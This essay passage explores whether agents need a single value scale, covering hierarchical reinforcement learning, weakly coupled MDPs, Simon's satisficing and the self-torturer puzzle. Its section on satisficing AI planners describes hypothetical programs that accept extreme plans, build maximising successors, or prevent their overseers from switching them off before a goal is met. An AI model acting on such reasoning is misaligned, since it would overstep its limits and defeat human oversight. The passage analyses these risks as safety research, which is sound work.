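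Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two losses that come from finishing every subtask. A robot may continue a subtask after an accident has made another one better. It may also have learned which subtasks to choose by assuming it would have to finish each one. They calculate the expected total in four cases for a small grid where every move subtracts 1 point.

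| How the robot learned to choose subtasks | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again at every move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expecting to finish each one | −12 | −11 |
| Expecting to choose again at every move | −14 | −8 |

The first robot saves one move when it can choose again, and three more when it also learns on the assumption that it can. A robot that learns to rely on choosing again and then can't does worst of all.

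In their experiments, the gains from letting robots choose a new subtask at every step varied widely. In one simulated building, about one move in three sent the robot to a random square. With four learned subtasks, robots that finished each subtask needed an average of 138 steps to reach the goal. The same robots needed 110 when they chose again at every step, and others trained to choose this way needed 73. In another test, a simulated walking robot succeeded 72% of the time when it could choose again and 49% when it could not, but in three similar tests the gain was only 2 or 3 percentage points. Robots that chose again at every step from the start of training did badly. Finishing a subtask takes an untrained robot to places it would seldom reach by choosing one move at a time.

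Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every move does no harm in a two-level hierarchy, if the robot has learned the best choices for the way it ran before. In deeper hierarchies, a subtask may have different rewards from its parent task. They give an example of this in which choosing again at a higher level makes the result worse.

According to the persistence argument, an agent must keep turning back towards one target. The taxi does this over the whole trip, but it gets its passenger home sooner because it readily gives up its lower-level targets.

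### A price for fuel

In these examples the subtasks compete only for time. Dietterich also considers a taxi with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out ends the trip with a penalty of 20 points. A new subtask, Refuel, uses Navigate to reach a filling station. Navigate can't learn to predict the penalty for running out without the fuel level, because the penalty comes during a move. Yet only Root should need the fuel level, it seems, since Root decides when to refuel. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to divide the reward, so that the penalty for moving is assigned to Navigate and the penalty for running out is assigned to Root.

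This works well because the shortest route also uses the least fuel. Suppose instead that the taxi can take a fast road, with six moves and nine units of fuel, or a slow one, with eight moves and six units. To choose between them, Navigate needs an exchange rate of λ points per unit of fuel. The fast road then loses 6 + 9λ points and the slow road loses 8 + 6λ, so the fast road is better when λ is less than 2/3. Root could set λ close to zero when the tank is full and raise it as the tank empties. Navigate would then need only λ, and could still ignore the fuel level, the passenger's destination and the distance to the filling station.

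Planners use prices in the same way when many separate problems draw on one supply. Researchers call this arrangement a weakly coupled Markov decision process. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of projects that run in parallel and share employees and trucks. Each project has its own states and rewards, and they affect one another only through the limits on what they share. If project *i* is in state *s*ᵢ, and action *a*ᵢ uses dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) trucks, a firm with *b* trucks must ensure at every step that

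Σᵢ dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ b.

A planner could in principle treat all the projects as one problem, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to handle. Ten taxis with 500 states each have about 10²⁷ joint states. Finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard, as Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025) note in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*. A fast general method would therefore also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

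El Shar and Jiang (2023), in *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks*, start from a standard way of simplifying the problem. The planner replaces the limit with a price, λ, for each truck used, and credits the firm with the same price for each truck left over. The reward at each step becomes

Σᵢ rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + λ · [b − Σᵢ dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)].

This is the Lagrangian again, as in the hospital budget, but for decisions that unfold over time. Nothing now connects the projects except the price, so the planner can solve each one separately, with rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λ · dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) as its reward. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by β, a number less than 1. Then the value of the whole priced problem is

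J(λ) = λb / (1 − β) + Σᵢ Hᵢ(λ),

where Hᵢ(λ) is the most that project *i* can earn at that price. The first term is the worth of the whole supply of trucks, now and in the future.

J(λ) is at least the best total the firm can achieve. Any plan that respects the limit earns at least as much in the priced problem, because of the credit for unused trucks, and the priced problem also allows plans that break the limit. So the planner can try different prices and keep the lowest J, knowing that no plan that respects the limit can do better. El Shar and Jiang have a program learn each subproblem at several prices and use the resulting bound to correct its estimates for the whole problem. In their tests on problems with up to ten subproblems, including charging electric cars and managing stock, this worked better than the methods they compared it with.

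### When one price isn't enough

In a simple example, two taxis share a fuel pump that can serve one of them an hour. In a busy hour, filling up is worth 10 points to one taxi and 6 to the other. In a quiet hour, it is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other. Half the hours are busy, and filling up in one hour doesn't affect the next. The best schedule always serves the taxi that gains more and earns an average of 6.5 points an hour.

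A price of 8 works in busy hours, because only one taxi wants the pump at that price, and a price of 2 works in quiet hours, but no constant price works in both. At a price of 4, both taxis want the pump in busy hours, which are half of the total, and neither wants it in quiet hours, so demand averages one taxi an hour. The bound at this price is 8 points an hour, which no real schedule can reach. If the price can change with the hour, the bound falls to 6.5, the true optimum.

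Ye, Zhu and Zhou (2014) show in *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* that a constant price is enough in every state exactly when some policy stays within the limit, uses up every resource that has a positive price, and solves each separate subproblem at that price. When no such policy exists, the bound may be too high, in some problems by an arbitrarily large factor. Ye and colleagues tighten the bound by working through possible futures one at a time and allowing a different price in each period.

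The price of the pump can change while the objective stays the same. A point counts equally in busy and quiet hours, but the pump is scarcer in busy ones. A taxi can therefore pay 8 points for the pump at noon and refuse to pay 4 at midnight without any change in its owner's values.

When there are many subproblems, a plan that meets the limit on average is often close to one that meets it every time. Suppose each taxi in a fleet needs a pump half the time, independently of the others. In a fleet of 100, the number needing one typically varies by about 5, or 5% of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, it varies by about 50, or 0.5%. A larger fleet wouldn't help if all the taxis had their busy hours at the same time, because the variations would no longer cancel out.

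Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind that holds even if all the subproblems are different. Their policy first computes the ideal action for each subproblem in every state, assuming the limits apply only on average. Then, at each step, it goes through the subproblems in a fixed order and assigns the ideal action to as many as possible without breaking a limit. Under mild assumptions, the average reward per subproblem falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times 1/√N, where *N* is the number of subproblems, so quadrupling *N* halves this bound.

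*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves this to a constant times 1/N for identical subproblems that meet some further conditions. Earlier planners often ranked the possible states of a subproblem and served subproblems in the highest-ranked states first. Hong and colleagues point out that when there are several budgets, and the amount an action uses from each depends on the state, a single ranking no longer determines how to balance the budgets. For example, it may be best to serve a project that needs many trucks and few employees first when trucks are plentiful and last when they are scarce, so the order of priority changes even though the planner's objective stays the same.

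### A standard that no subtask holds

Each of these systems has a single reward for the whole task, which makes the parts fit together. MAXQ keeps this reward separate from pseudo-rewards by storing two sets of completion values for each subtask. Pseudo-rewards guide the choices inside a subtask but never enter the totals that its parent uses, so Root can compare Get with Refuel on the same scale. Without the reward for the whole task, nobody could say that the nearest door was the wrong one or calculate how much fuel is worth. This is good evidence for Claim A, and for Claim B wherever the subtasks share a resource.

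But the subtasks don't contain this standard. Navigate would drive just as well for a Root that earned points by taking passengers as far as possible from where they wanted to go, so you couldn't learn what a trip was for by watching Navigate drive. In Soares's sense, Navigate wants to reach whatever address it receives, because it steers there reliably even when the taxi slides sideways.

One could object that the programmer has done the hard part. In Dietterich's method, she chooses the subtasks, decides when each one ends and guesses the pseudo-rewards. If she gets this wrong, the robot may walk between two rooms forever. A robot that had to invent its own subtasks for an unfamiliar job would need some way to check them against the purpose of the job, as she does. This is a strong reason to expect some part of a capable planner to represent the aim of the whole task, whether that part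 is a learned program or, in systems that split work among language models, a sentence in a prompt. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same aim in the next task. The 20 points for a delivery are part of the taxi problem, and another problem could have a different Root that calls the same Navigate.

A programmer could also put several jobs under one Root, or add up the rewards from every project a firm runs. One standard would then cover all of them, and the price of a truck would be the same on every site that day. But as with the contractor's two jobs, sharing trucks doesn't determine how much success on one project is worth relative to success on another, so she would have to decide that first.

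## An animal with several needs: satisficing without a common scale

An animal has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, mostly one at a time, and it isn't told how much each is worth. Herbert Simon thought it could survive without ever working this out. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described the rule he later called satisficing, which is to accept the first option that meets set thresholds instead of looking for the best one. That paper dealt with the chooser, while *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) dealt with the chooser's surroundings.

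The second paper is about an imaginary animal on a flat plain with a network of paths. Heaps of food, each enough for one meal, lie at random points where paths meet. The animal wanders at random until it sees food, walks to it, eats, and rests until it has to look again. The biologist Franks (1994), in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, works through the mathematics, which has four parameters:

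- *p* is the share of meeting points that have food.
- *d* is the average number of paths that lead on from each point.
- *v* is the number of moves ahead that the animal can see.
- *H* is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Every move brings dᵛ new points into view. The animal needs *v* moves to reach any food it sees at the edge of its vision, so it has H − v moves in which to search. It starves if none of the points that come into view in that time has food, and the chance of this is

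Q = (1 − p)^[(H − v) · dᵛ].

Its chance of surviving until the next meal is P = 1 − Q.

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, the animal sees three moves ahead, and it has 100 moves (H − v) to find food. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, with a 9.5% chance that at least one has food. The chance of finding none in 100 moves, *Q*, is about 0.000045, so the animal starves about once in 22,000 meals. With a third more time to search, it would starve less than once in 500,000 meals. If it could see four moves ahead, the risk would be below one in 10⁴⁰. A blind animal that found food only by stepping on it would have about a 1% chance of a meal in 100 moves. So this animal can live safely with a very simple rule for choosing, as long as it can see far enough ahead, store enough energy and live where there is enough food.

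### Several needs, one at a time

Simon extended the scheme to several needs and developed it further in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Each need has a drive that grows with the time since the animal last met it, and grows faster if the animal can store little of what it needs. When a drive is strong enough, the animal starts a search. If it is already busy with another need, it deals with the new one later, unless the new one becomes urgent enough to interrupt. For regular needs, such as sleep, the animal can set aside a fixed part of each day.

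The thresholds have to suit the animal's stores and surroundings. If Simon's animal starts looking for food when it has enough stored for 53 moves, it has 50 moves to find some and starves about once in 150 meals. If it waits until it has enough for 33 moves, it starves about once in 20.

Simon adds that the scheme works only if meeting all the needs takes a small part of the animal's time. In his example, the animal searches for 10.5 moves on average and then walks three more to its meal. It must eat at least once every 103 moves, so food takes up about 13% of its time. Two or three needs like this would fit comfortably, but seven would take up 92% of its time, and a run of bad luck with one would soon endanger the others.

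Simon concluded that an animal in this position needs no utility function and no way of calculating rates of substitution between its wants, such as how much water a meal is worth. It has more than enough time to bring every need up to its threshold, so it never has to trade one need off against another.

### One body, two motives

Some biologists think an animal must compare its motives in common units. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, traces one version of their argument back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington and cites McFarland and Sibly's 1975 paper for it. An animal has one set of legs, so it can't walk to the river and the berry bush at once. Hunger and thirst both have to act through the same muscles, which biologists call the final common path. Something has to determine whether hunger or thirst controls the legs,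 and McFarland and Sibly argued that this requires comparing them in common units.

In Simon's queue, the animal meets whichever need arose first, without comparing them. If both needs are urgent, it could follow a fixed rule that water always comes before food. It could also go to whichever store is closer to empty, which does put hunger and thirst on one scale. But that scale only determines which need the animal meets next. It doesn't determine how many berries the animal would give up for a mouthful of water, and Claim B requires a scale that does.

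McNamara and Houston made a different argument in 1986, that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a common currency for the benefits and drawbacks of different actions. McNamara, Houston and Collins later used reproductive value as the currency, roughly the number of descendants an animal can expect to leave from its present state. *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, by Houston, Fromhage and McNamara, uses it to compare effects on energy reserves, injury, death and the rate of reproduction.

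Suppose a bird can feed in the open, where there is more food but a 2% chance that a hawk kills it, or in the bushes, where it is safe. If it is hungry, a meal in the open would raise its reproductive value to 0.8, and a meal in the bushes would raise it to 0.6. The open is better, because 0.98 × 0.8 is about 0.78, which is more than 0.6. If the bird is already well fed, the two meals would leave it at 0.96 and 0.95. The bushes are now better, because 0.98 × 0.96 is about 0.94, which is less than 0.95. So the bird takes the risk only when it is hungry, even though the standard, expected descendants, is the same in both cases.

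A bird could make both of these choices without multiplying anything, by following a threshold rule such as feeding in the open only when its reserves are below half. Spurrett distinguishes two kinds of currency that people often confuse. An ultimate currency is any single ranking that fits an animal's behaviour, whether or not the animal uses it. A proximal currency is one that the animal's brain represents and uses to choose.

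Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. They don't eat their own eggs while laying them, because laying releases a hormone that stops the mouth from moving. An observer could say that a slug values its offspring more than a meal, but the slug doesn't need to compare the two to behave this way.

Rats are a better case for a proximal currency. Shizgal and Conover (1996) let them choose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, and found that the rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of their separate values. They inferred that the rat's brain represents both rewards on one scale. Even if they are right, that scale is not reproductive value. Animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment, which a biologist would not have predicted from a fitness currency fitted to their behaviour in the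 wild. For the same reason, a ranking that fits everything an agent has done so far may poorly predict what it will do in a new context.

### The search for value in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for a proximal currency directly, mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Many neurons there fire more when an animal sees an option it prefers. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that this firing doesn't show that the brain computes values. They define a value as a number that belongs to an option regardless of the alternatives and can be compared across goods as different as food and free time. They accept that the brain can calculate such a number when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

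They point out that in the experiment that first found these neurons, the response to an option depended on the alternative. The neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was a better option, A, and strongly when it was a worse one, C. When experimenters present two options one after the other, the response to the second reflects the difference between them. A brain that compared options by looking up their values would need those values before the comparison, but these signals look like its result. The neurons also differ from one another, with some firing more for better options, others firing less, and most showing no relation to value. With only three or four options in an experiment, neurons that merely identified each option could produce this pattern by chance.

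Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons represent value on one scale. If they do, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. Shizgal and Conover's rats passed a similar behavioural test, but behaviour can't show how neurons represent the sum.

They instead favour the view that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens any action that turns out better than expected may end up always taking the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets the most juice possible, but these strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

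An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When the experimenters then offered them the worse of the rewarding options against the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair. This is evidence that people can learn to choose well within each context without a context-invariant ranking, but that without one they can choose badly between options from different contexts.

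Others have defended value signals. World Wide's *Value Signals*, the summary of a talk, says that evidence linking such signals to choices had been only correlational, but its title states that values in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. Researchers have tested this by passing electric currents through the region in monkeys that were choosing between juices. A weak current made the monkeys choose as if an offer had become more valuable, and a stronger one made their choices more erratic. This is good evidence that the signals help cause the choice rather than only accompany it. But the monkeys were comparing only drinks, so the result doesn't show whether they weigh thirst against fear or sleep in the same units.

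If the brain has a common scale, it may be outside the orbitofrontal cortex. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found a group of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex that coded the value of a choice the same way across the features that made it valuable, while orbitofrontal neurons coded value relative to the animal's recent choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) add in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced. They describe an emerging view that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes, including valuable ones.

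### Where thresholds fail

Simon's animal does well because food is common enough and no other animal competes for it. If food became ten times rarer, with one heap per 100,000 points, the animal would starve before its next meal 37% of the time. Franks discusses a classification of environments by the social scientist Fred Emery, in which Simon's plain is the simplest type. Food lies at random there, so the animal can't learn where to find it. In a more crowded environment, a rival could eat what Simon's animal leaves while it rests. The biologists Stephens and Krebs criticised satisficing on similar grounds, and Franks grants that competition should replace merely sufficient behaviour with efficient behaviour. He still thinks Simon was right that a complex environment limits how well any animal can choose.

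Scarcity also brings needs into conflict. Suppose an animal has a few safe hours a day to feed and drink. The time it spends feeding determines its chance of not starving before the next day, and the time it spends drinking determines its chance of not dying of thirst.

| Hours spent on a need | Chance of surviving that need |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 95% |

The animal dies if it neglects either need completely, and the two risks are independent. Its rule is to feed until its chance of surviving hunger is 90%, then drink until its chance of surviving thirst is 90%, then rest. With six hours, it feeds for three and drinks for three, which gives it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving the day, and no other split into whole hours gives it a better chance.

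In a drought the animal has only four hours. It spends three feeding, as before, and has one left for drinking, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Spending two hours on each would have raised that to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The third hour of feeding raised its chance of surviving hunger by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9, while a second hour of drinking would have raised its chance of surviving thirst by three-fifths, from 0.5 to 0.8.

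The animal got more food than it would have with the even split, so this allocation isn't dominated like those in the hospital budget. It is a mistake only because both needs count towards staying alive.

Simon's partial remedy was to have a satisficer lower its thresholds when it keeps failing to meet them and raise them when it succeeds easily. If the animal in the drought lowered both to 80%, it would find the even split without comparing food with water. But that works because an hour of drinking does exactly as much against thirst as an hour of feeding does against hunger. Suppose instead that the first hour of drinking brought the chance of surviving thirst to 60%, and further hours added almost nothing. The animal would then do best with three hours of feeding and one of drinking, which gives it a 54% chance of surviving the day. But if it lowered both thresholds together until it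 could meet them, at 60%, it would stop feeding after two hours and have only a 48% chance of surviving.

Thresholds can also fail when there is plenty of time. Suppose the animal stops eating once it has enough food for 100 moves, and rests for the afternoon. Overnight the nearby pool dries up, and the next one is 110 moves away, with no food on the way. The animal could have found the extra food it needed that afternoon. A higher threshold would have saved it, but in most years the extra eating would be unnecessary and would expose it to hawks. The best threshold for food depends on how far away the water is likely to be. An animal that adjusts the threshold for one need to the state of its others is already trading those needs off against each other, even if it has no number for what any of them is worth.

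So the resource argument is strongest where needs compete for something scarce or where a surplus of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. An animal that seldom faces either condition gains little from a common scale, which takes time and brain tissue to use. Different needs can guide its behavior at different times, like the context-activated drives in shard theory.

### Satisficing in a powerful planner

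Some people hope that AI systems could satisfice too, and so work without pushing any goal to extremes. One difficulty is that satisficing sets a minimum for the result but no maximum. Suppose a town uses a planning program to find a way to store at least 100 days' grain. Buying every farm in the region would meet the threshold, and the program may accept that plan if it evaluates it first. Simon's animal can't make this mistake, because it sees only about a thousand points at a time and the first meal in view is always an ordinary one.

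The danger depends on where the plans come from. Suppose the program draws them at random from the plans that people would ordinarily propose, and accepts the first that passes. Then

P(extreme | passes) ≤ P(extreme) / P(passes).

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is extreme and one in 10 is accepted, at most one accepted plan in 1,000 is extreme. AI researcher Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" relies on a similar bound. It ranks ordinary plans by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from, say, the top tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. The protection weakens as the task gets harder. If the town wants so much grain that only one ordinary plan in 1,000 would supply it, up to one accepted plan in 10 could be extreme. Many of the long projects people want AI for are so hard that hardly any ordinary plan would accomplish them.

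The town could also set more thresholds. Simon remarked that a hungry gentleman wants to dine in his dinner jacket, with a knife and fork, on roast beef he obtained legally, and that there is no need to single out one of these conditions as the goal. Likewise, the town could require that the grain cost less than $2 million and that the farmers keep their land. These thresholds would prevent the town from buying every farm, but not from causing harms that nobody thought to list.

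Another idea is to cap the goal. The program scores 1 if the town has at least 100 days' grain and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by collecting more. But if it maximises its expected score, it chooses the action *a* with the highest

EU(a) = P(at least 100 days' grain | a).

With the cap in place, the program no longer seeks unlimited grain, but it still favors any plan that makes success more certain, so a 99.9% chance beats a 99% chance. This gives it a reason to build a second granary in case the first burns down, to hire guards for both, and to prevent the council from switching it off before the harvest.

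A cap can also encourage gambling. A bird that needs 10 seeds to survive the night might have to choose between a patch that always yields 8 and one that yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird can survive only if it chooses the second. Biologists call this risk-sensitive foraging. The gamble makes sense for the bird, but a town would not want its grain program to risk everything on one purchase just because the safe ones would leave it a day short.

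One reply is that the program with a capped goal isn't satisficing. It maximises a probability, whereas Simon's animal eats and then rests, without looking for a second meal in case something happens to the first. A satisficing program would accept the first plan it found with, say, a 95% chance of success, and would have no reason to look for one with 99%. But that first plan could be extreme, and could even be to build a second program that maximises. Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about trained laziness in systems that modify themselves apply here too.

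Simon's other stopping rules could help with this. A search can end when a set amount of time runs out, with the program taking the best plan found so far, or when every method on a fixed list has failed. Limits on how long a program may plan and how much it may spend leave it less room to build successors or buy up farms, whatever its goal is. These limits work only if the program can't remove them and someone chooses them well.

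The thresholds for the parts of a long task also have to come from the whole. If a project has 20 stages that must all succeed, and the program accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success for each, the project has only a 36% chance of succeeding. To have a 95% chance overall, it needs about 99.7% at every stage, while a project with two stages needs only about 97.5% at each. A satisficing planner therefore has to look beyond its current stage to know what counts as good enough, as Claim A would lead us to expect.

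## A person with a long project: plans and commitments in place of a ranking

A person can ruin a long project without ever making a choice that looks wrong at the time. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes an imaginary man who agrees to wear a device that passes a constant electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting, for which he is paid $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, but he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. Each week he may try as many settings as he likes before the dial returns to where it was, so he knows how the higher settings feel.

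1. Whatever the setting, the next one feels the same and pays $10,000 more, so he prefers it.
2. He therefore turns the dial up every week.
3. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

His preferences run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function fits these preferences, because utility would have to rise at every step from 0 to 1,000 and still be lower at 1,000 than at 0. He didn't go wrong by changing his mind, since he applied the same rule to the same kind of offer every week.

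Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. One more bite won't make anyone fatter, but a great many bites will, and pleasant moments of idleness can add up to a wasted life.

Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that writing a book has the same structure. A writer has to work on many occasions, but she could skip any one of them and still finish. Often she would rather do something else, since one session matters so little. If she did so every time, she would never finish the book, and she would rather work at every session than let that happen. Soares's persistence argument is about obstacles, but this writer can fail to finish even when nothing gets in her way.

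### A complete ranking

One repair is to give the man a complete, transitive ranking of all 1,001 settings. Let u(n) be the value to him of stopping at setting *n*, with the money and the pain both counted. Then

u(1000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1000) − u(999)].

He prefers 0 to 1,000, so the left side is negative. At least one bracket on the right must then be negative too, and he should refuse to take the step it represents.

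Suppose that his net gain at setting n, in units of $10,000, is u(n) = n − n²/600. The first step brings about $17 worth of pain. The step from 300 to 301 brings $10,017 worth, which is more than the $10,000 he gains, so he should stop at 300. He doesn't need to find that exact setting, because he loses only $17 if he stops one setting too early or too late, and about $42,000 out of a net gain of $1.5 million if he misses by fifty.

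The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that he could indirectly detect a change he can't feel, so it can make sense to charge him $10,017 for it. If he tried the settings many times and described his pain each time, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. His descriptions must change somewhere between no pain and agony, so some neighbouring settings must differ in how much pain he should expect.

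Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They also describe Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as the self-torturer would at the setting where he ought to stop. Researchers offer Barry what the self-torturer is paid for one turn of the dial if he takes a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. If Barry has the self-torturer's ranking and wealth, he must refuse, even though no further offers will follow. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this very hard to believe.

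A defender of the ranking can accept it. If each of the 1,000 steps brought at most $10,000 worth of pain, and these amounts added up, all of them together would bring at most $10 million worth. But the man would pay more than that to undo them. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the amounts add up this way, because they think money can make up for pain only until the pain reaches some vague threshold.

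Another example doesn't depend on imperceptible differences. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, regardless of how many came before. Someone who smokes twenty a day for about 14 years has a 63% chance of getting it. If every cigarette is equally pleasant, a person with a fixed ranking who has good reason to smoke the first has as much reason to smoke each of the others. She can abstain entirely or keep smoking forever, but she can't smoke a few and then quit, even though that seems perfectly sensible. This conclusion depends on the pleasure never fading, which is unlikely with real cigarettes.

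### A plan to stop

The man could instead decide beforehand where to stop. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson in which the man compares, say, every fiftieth setting instead of neighbouring ones. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but finds 350 clearly worse than one of them, he plans to stop at 300.

When he reaches 300, though, 301 still feels the same and pays $10,000 more. Quinn held that a reasonable strategy remains binding if it correctly anticipated all the facts. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, resolute choice, in which a person carries out her earlier plan even if she would choose differently when deciding afresh. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that under a strong version of this idea, in which only the ranking she had when she made the resolution counts,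 she would be rather like a machine locked into its plan.

McClennen hoped to base such plans on a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, doubts that this can be a bargain, because the earlier self will be gone when the later self acts and can't respond if the later self breaks it.

Bratman's theory starts from the idea that plans are useful to people with limited time to think. Suppose a writer has decided to write a history of her county's bridges. Because the subject is settled, she doesn't reconsider it every morning. The plan gives her problems to solve, such as how to get into the county archive. It also filters her options, so if a friend suggests a holiday in the week of her archive visit, she can say no without much thought. The plan is partial, and she can work out the order of the chapters later.

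Bratman added a condition about regret to explain why the self-torturer should keep to his plan. A person should stick to a resolution if she would later be glad she had and would regret it if she hadn't. Bratman thought the self-torturer would regret going past his planned setting, because he would then have little reason to keep to any later decision and would probably continue to setting 1,000.

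Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason why a rational person would keep going after passing his planned stopping point. If he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has more money and feels no worse. White objects that a man who never made a plan, and drifts up to 1,000, has broken no rule about keeping plans but has plainly gone wrong.

White therefore proposes that, whether or not the man has a plan, he may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. This rule is close to Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down, although Thornley's proof doesn't cover circular preferences. White's rule still requires the man to rank some distant settings against one another, so it replaces a fine ranking with a coarse one.

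### Enough writing, at no particular time

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the trouble comes from assessing a long project one moment at a time. They call a project vague if it has no definite point of completion and takes many actions, none of which is necessary on its own. Writing a book is vague in this sense, because there is no particular minute at which the writer must work or lose the book. Buying milk on the way home is not, because if there are seven shops on the route and a man has passed six, he must stop at the seventh.

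On their account, a vague project requires only that the writer do enough work over the whole period. On any given afternoon, she may work even though she would prefer to read the newspaper, but she doesn't have to. If she never works, she has been irrational over the whole period, though not on any one afternoon. Likewise, the self-torturer must stop at an acceptable setting, and many settings are acceptable.

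*Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) extends this to almost everything people do. Simon recommended satisficing for creatures with limited powers of choice, but Tenenbaum thinks even an ideally rational person would have to do it. Someone baking a cake while enjoying the radio could always listen for another millisecond without ruining the cake, so no combination of cake and radio is best. She can only stop at a point that gives her enough of both.

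People often can't rely on judgement alone to decide when to work on a long project, so they adopt policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A writer who gives herself a year for an 80,000-word book needs 40 such weeks and can skip 12. Once she has skipped 12, she must write every remaining week to finish on time. The policy gives her a limit on skipped weeks that the project itself lacked, although she could just as reasonably have chosen 75,000 words or 14 months.

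*Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* objects that these aims are graded, not vague. A person wants less pain and a better book, and it would be strange to aim at a vague level that counts as good enough. If that is right, each skipped afternoon makes the book slightly worse, and the writer can weigh that loss against the newspaper. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the account doesn't escape the paradox of the heap, in which a heap always seems to remain a heap after losing one grain. We don't usually revise our theory of choice because of that paradox.

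White thinks the account is incomplete. Suppose a writer learns that the nuclear plant near her office is leaking. Staying to work on her article will shorten her life, and she can write it just as well at home. She should obviously leave, even though typing is the kind of action her article needs. A rule could require her to leave because leaving makes a real difference to one project and staying makes none to the other. But that rule would also seem to require the self-torturer to take every payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain when the permission to act for a vague project applies, and White finds no such explanation in their paper.

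Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, asks why anyone should settle for good enough when something great is available. If the man finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find life at setting 20 great, staying at 0 seems irrational. She suggests sorting outcomes into categories, such as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good and great, and, when no single outcome is best, stopping somewhere in the best available category. This again brings back a ranking, though with only a few levels.

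### What a commitment fixes

Anyone can write down a utility function that fits a plan, such as one that gives 1 to stopping at setting 300 and 0 to everything else. But this function leaves out the exchange rate between money and pain. Suppose the payment rises to $20,000 a step when the man reaches 300. Under the ranking u(n) = n − n²/600, which includes such a rate, he should now go on to 600. He can't work this out from the plan to stop at 300, so he can only keep to the plan or reconsider it.

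A commitment can still prevent waste. In an example of Tenenbaum's that Andreou discusses, Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He spends $200 on a ball and net, then changes his mind ten minutes later and decides to be a stay-at-home father, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD. He could have had the same life with $200 more, so his pair of choices is dominated. If he had kept to his first decision, he would have avoided the waste without comparing the two careers. Tenenbaum thinks Larry is irrational only if he changes his mind so often that he ends up without enough money. Andreou thinks something has gone wrong even if his finances only slip from good to satisfactory.

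So a commitment can keep one project on course, as Claim A requires, without supplying the exchange rate in Claim B or settling how the project compares with everything else. Tenenbaum imagines a singer who takes up marathon running and finds that she can't sing well while she trains. His theory requires her to revise at least one of these aims but doesn't specify which one or by how much. She could sing a lot and run decently, or run seriously and sing now and then.

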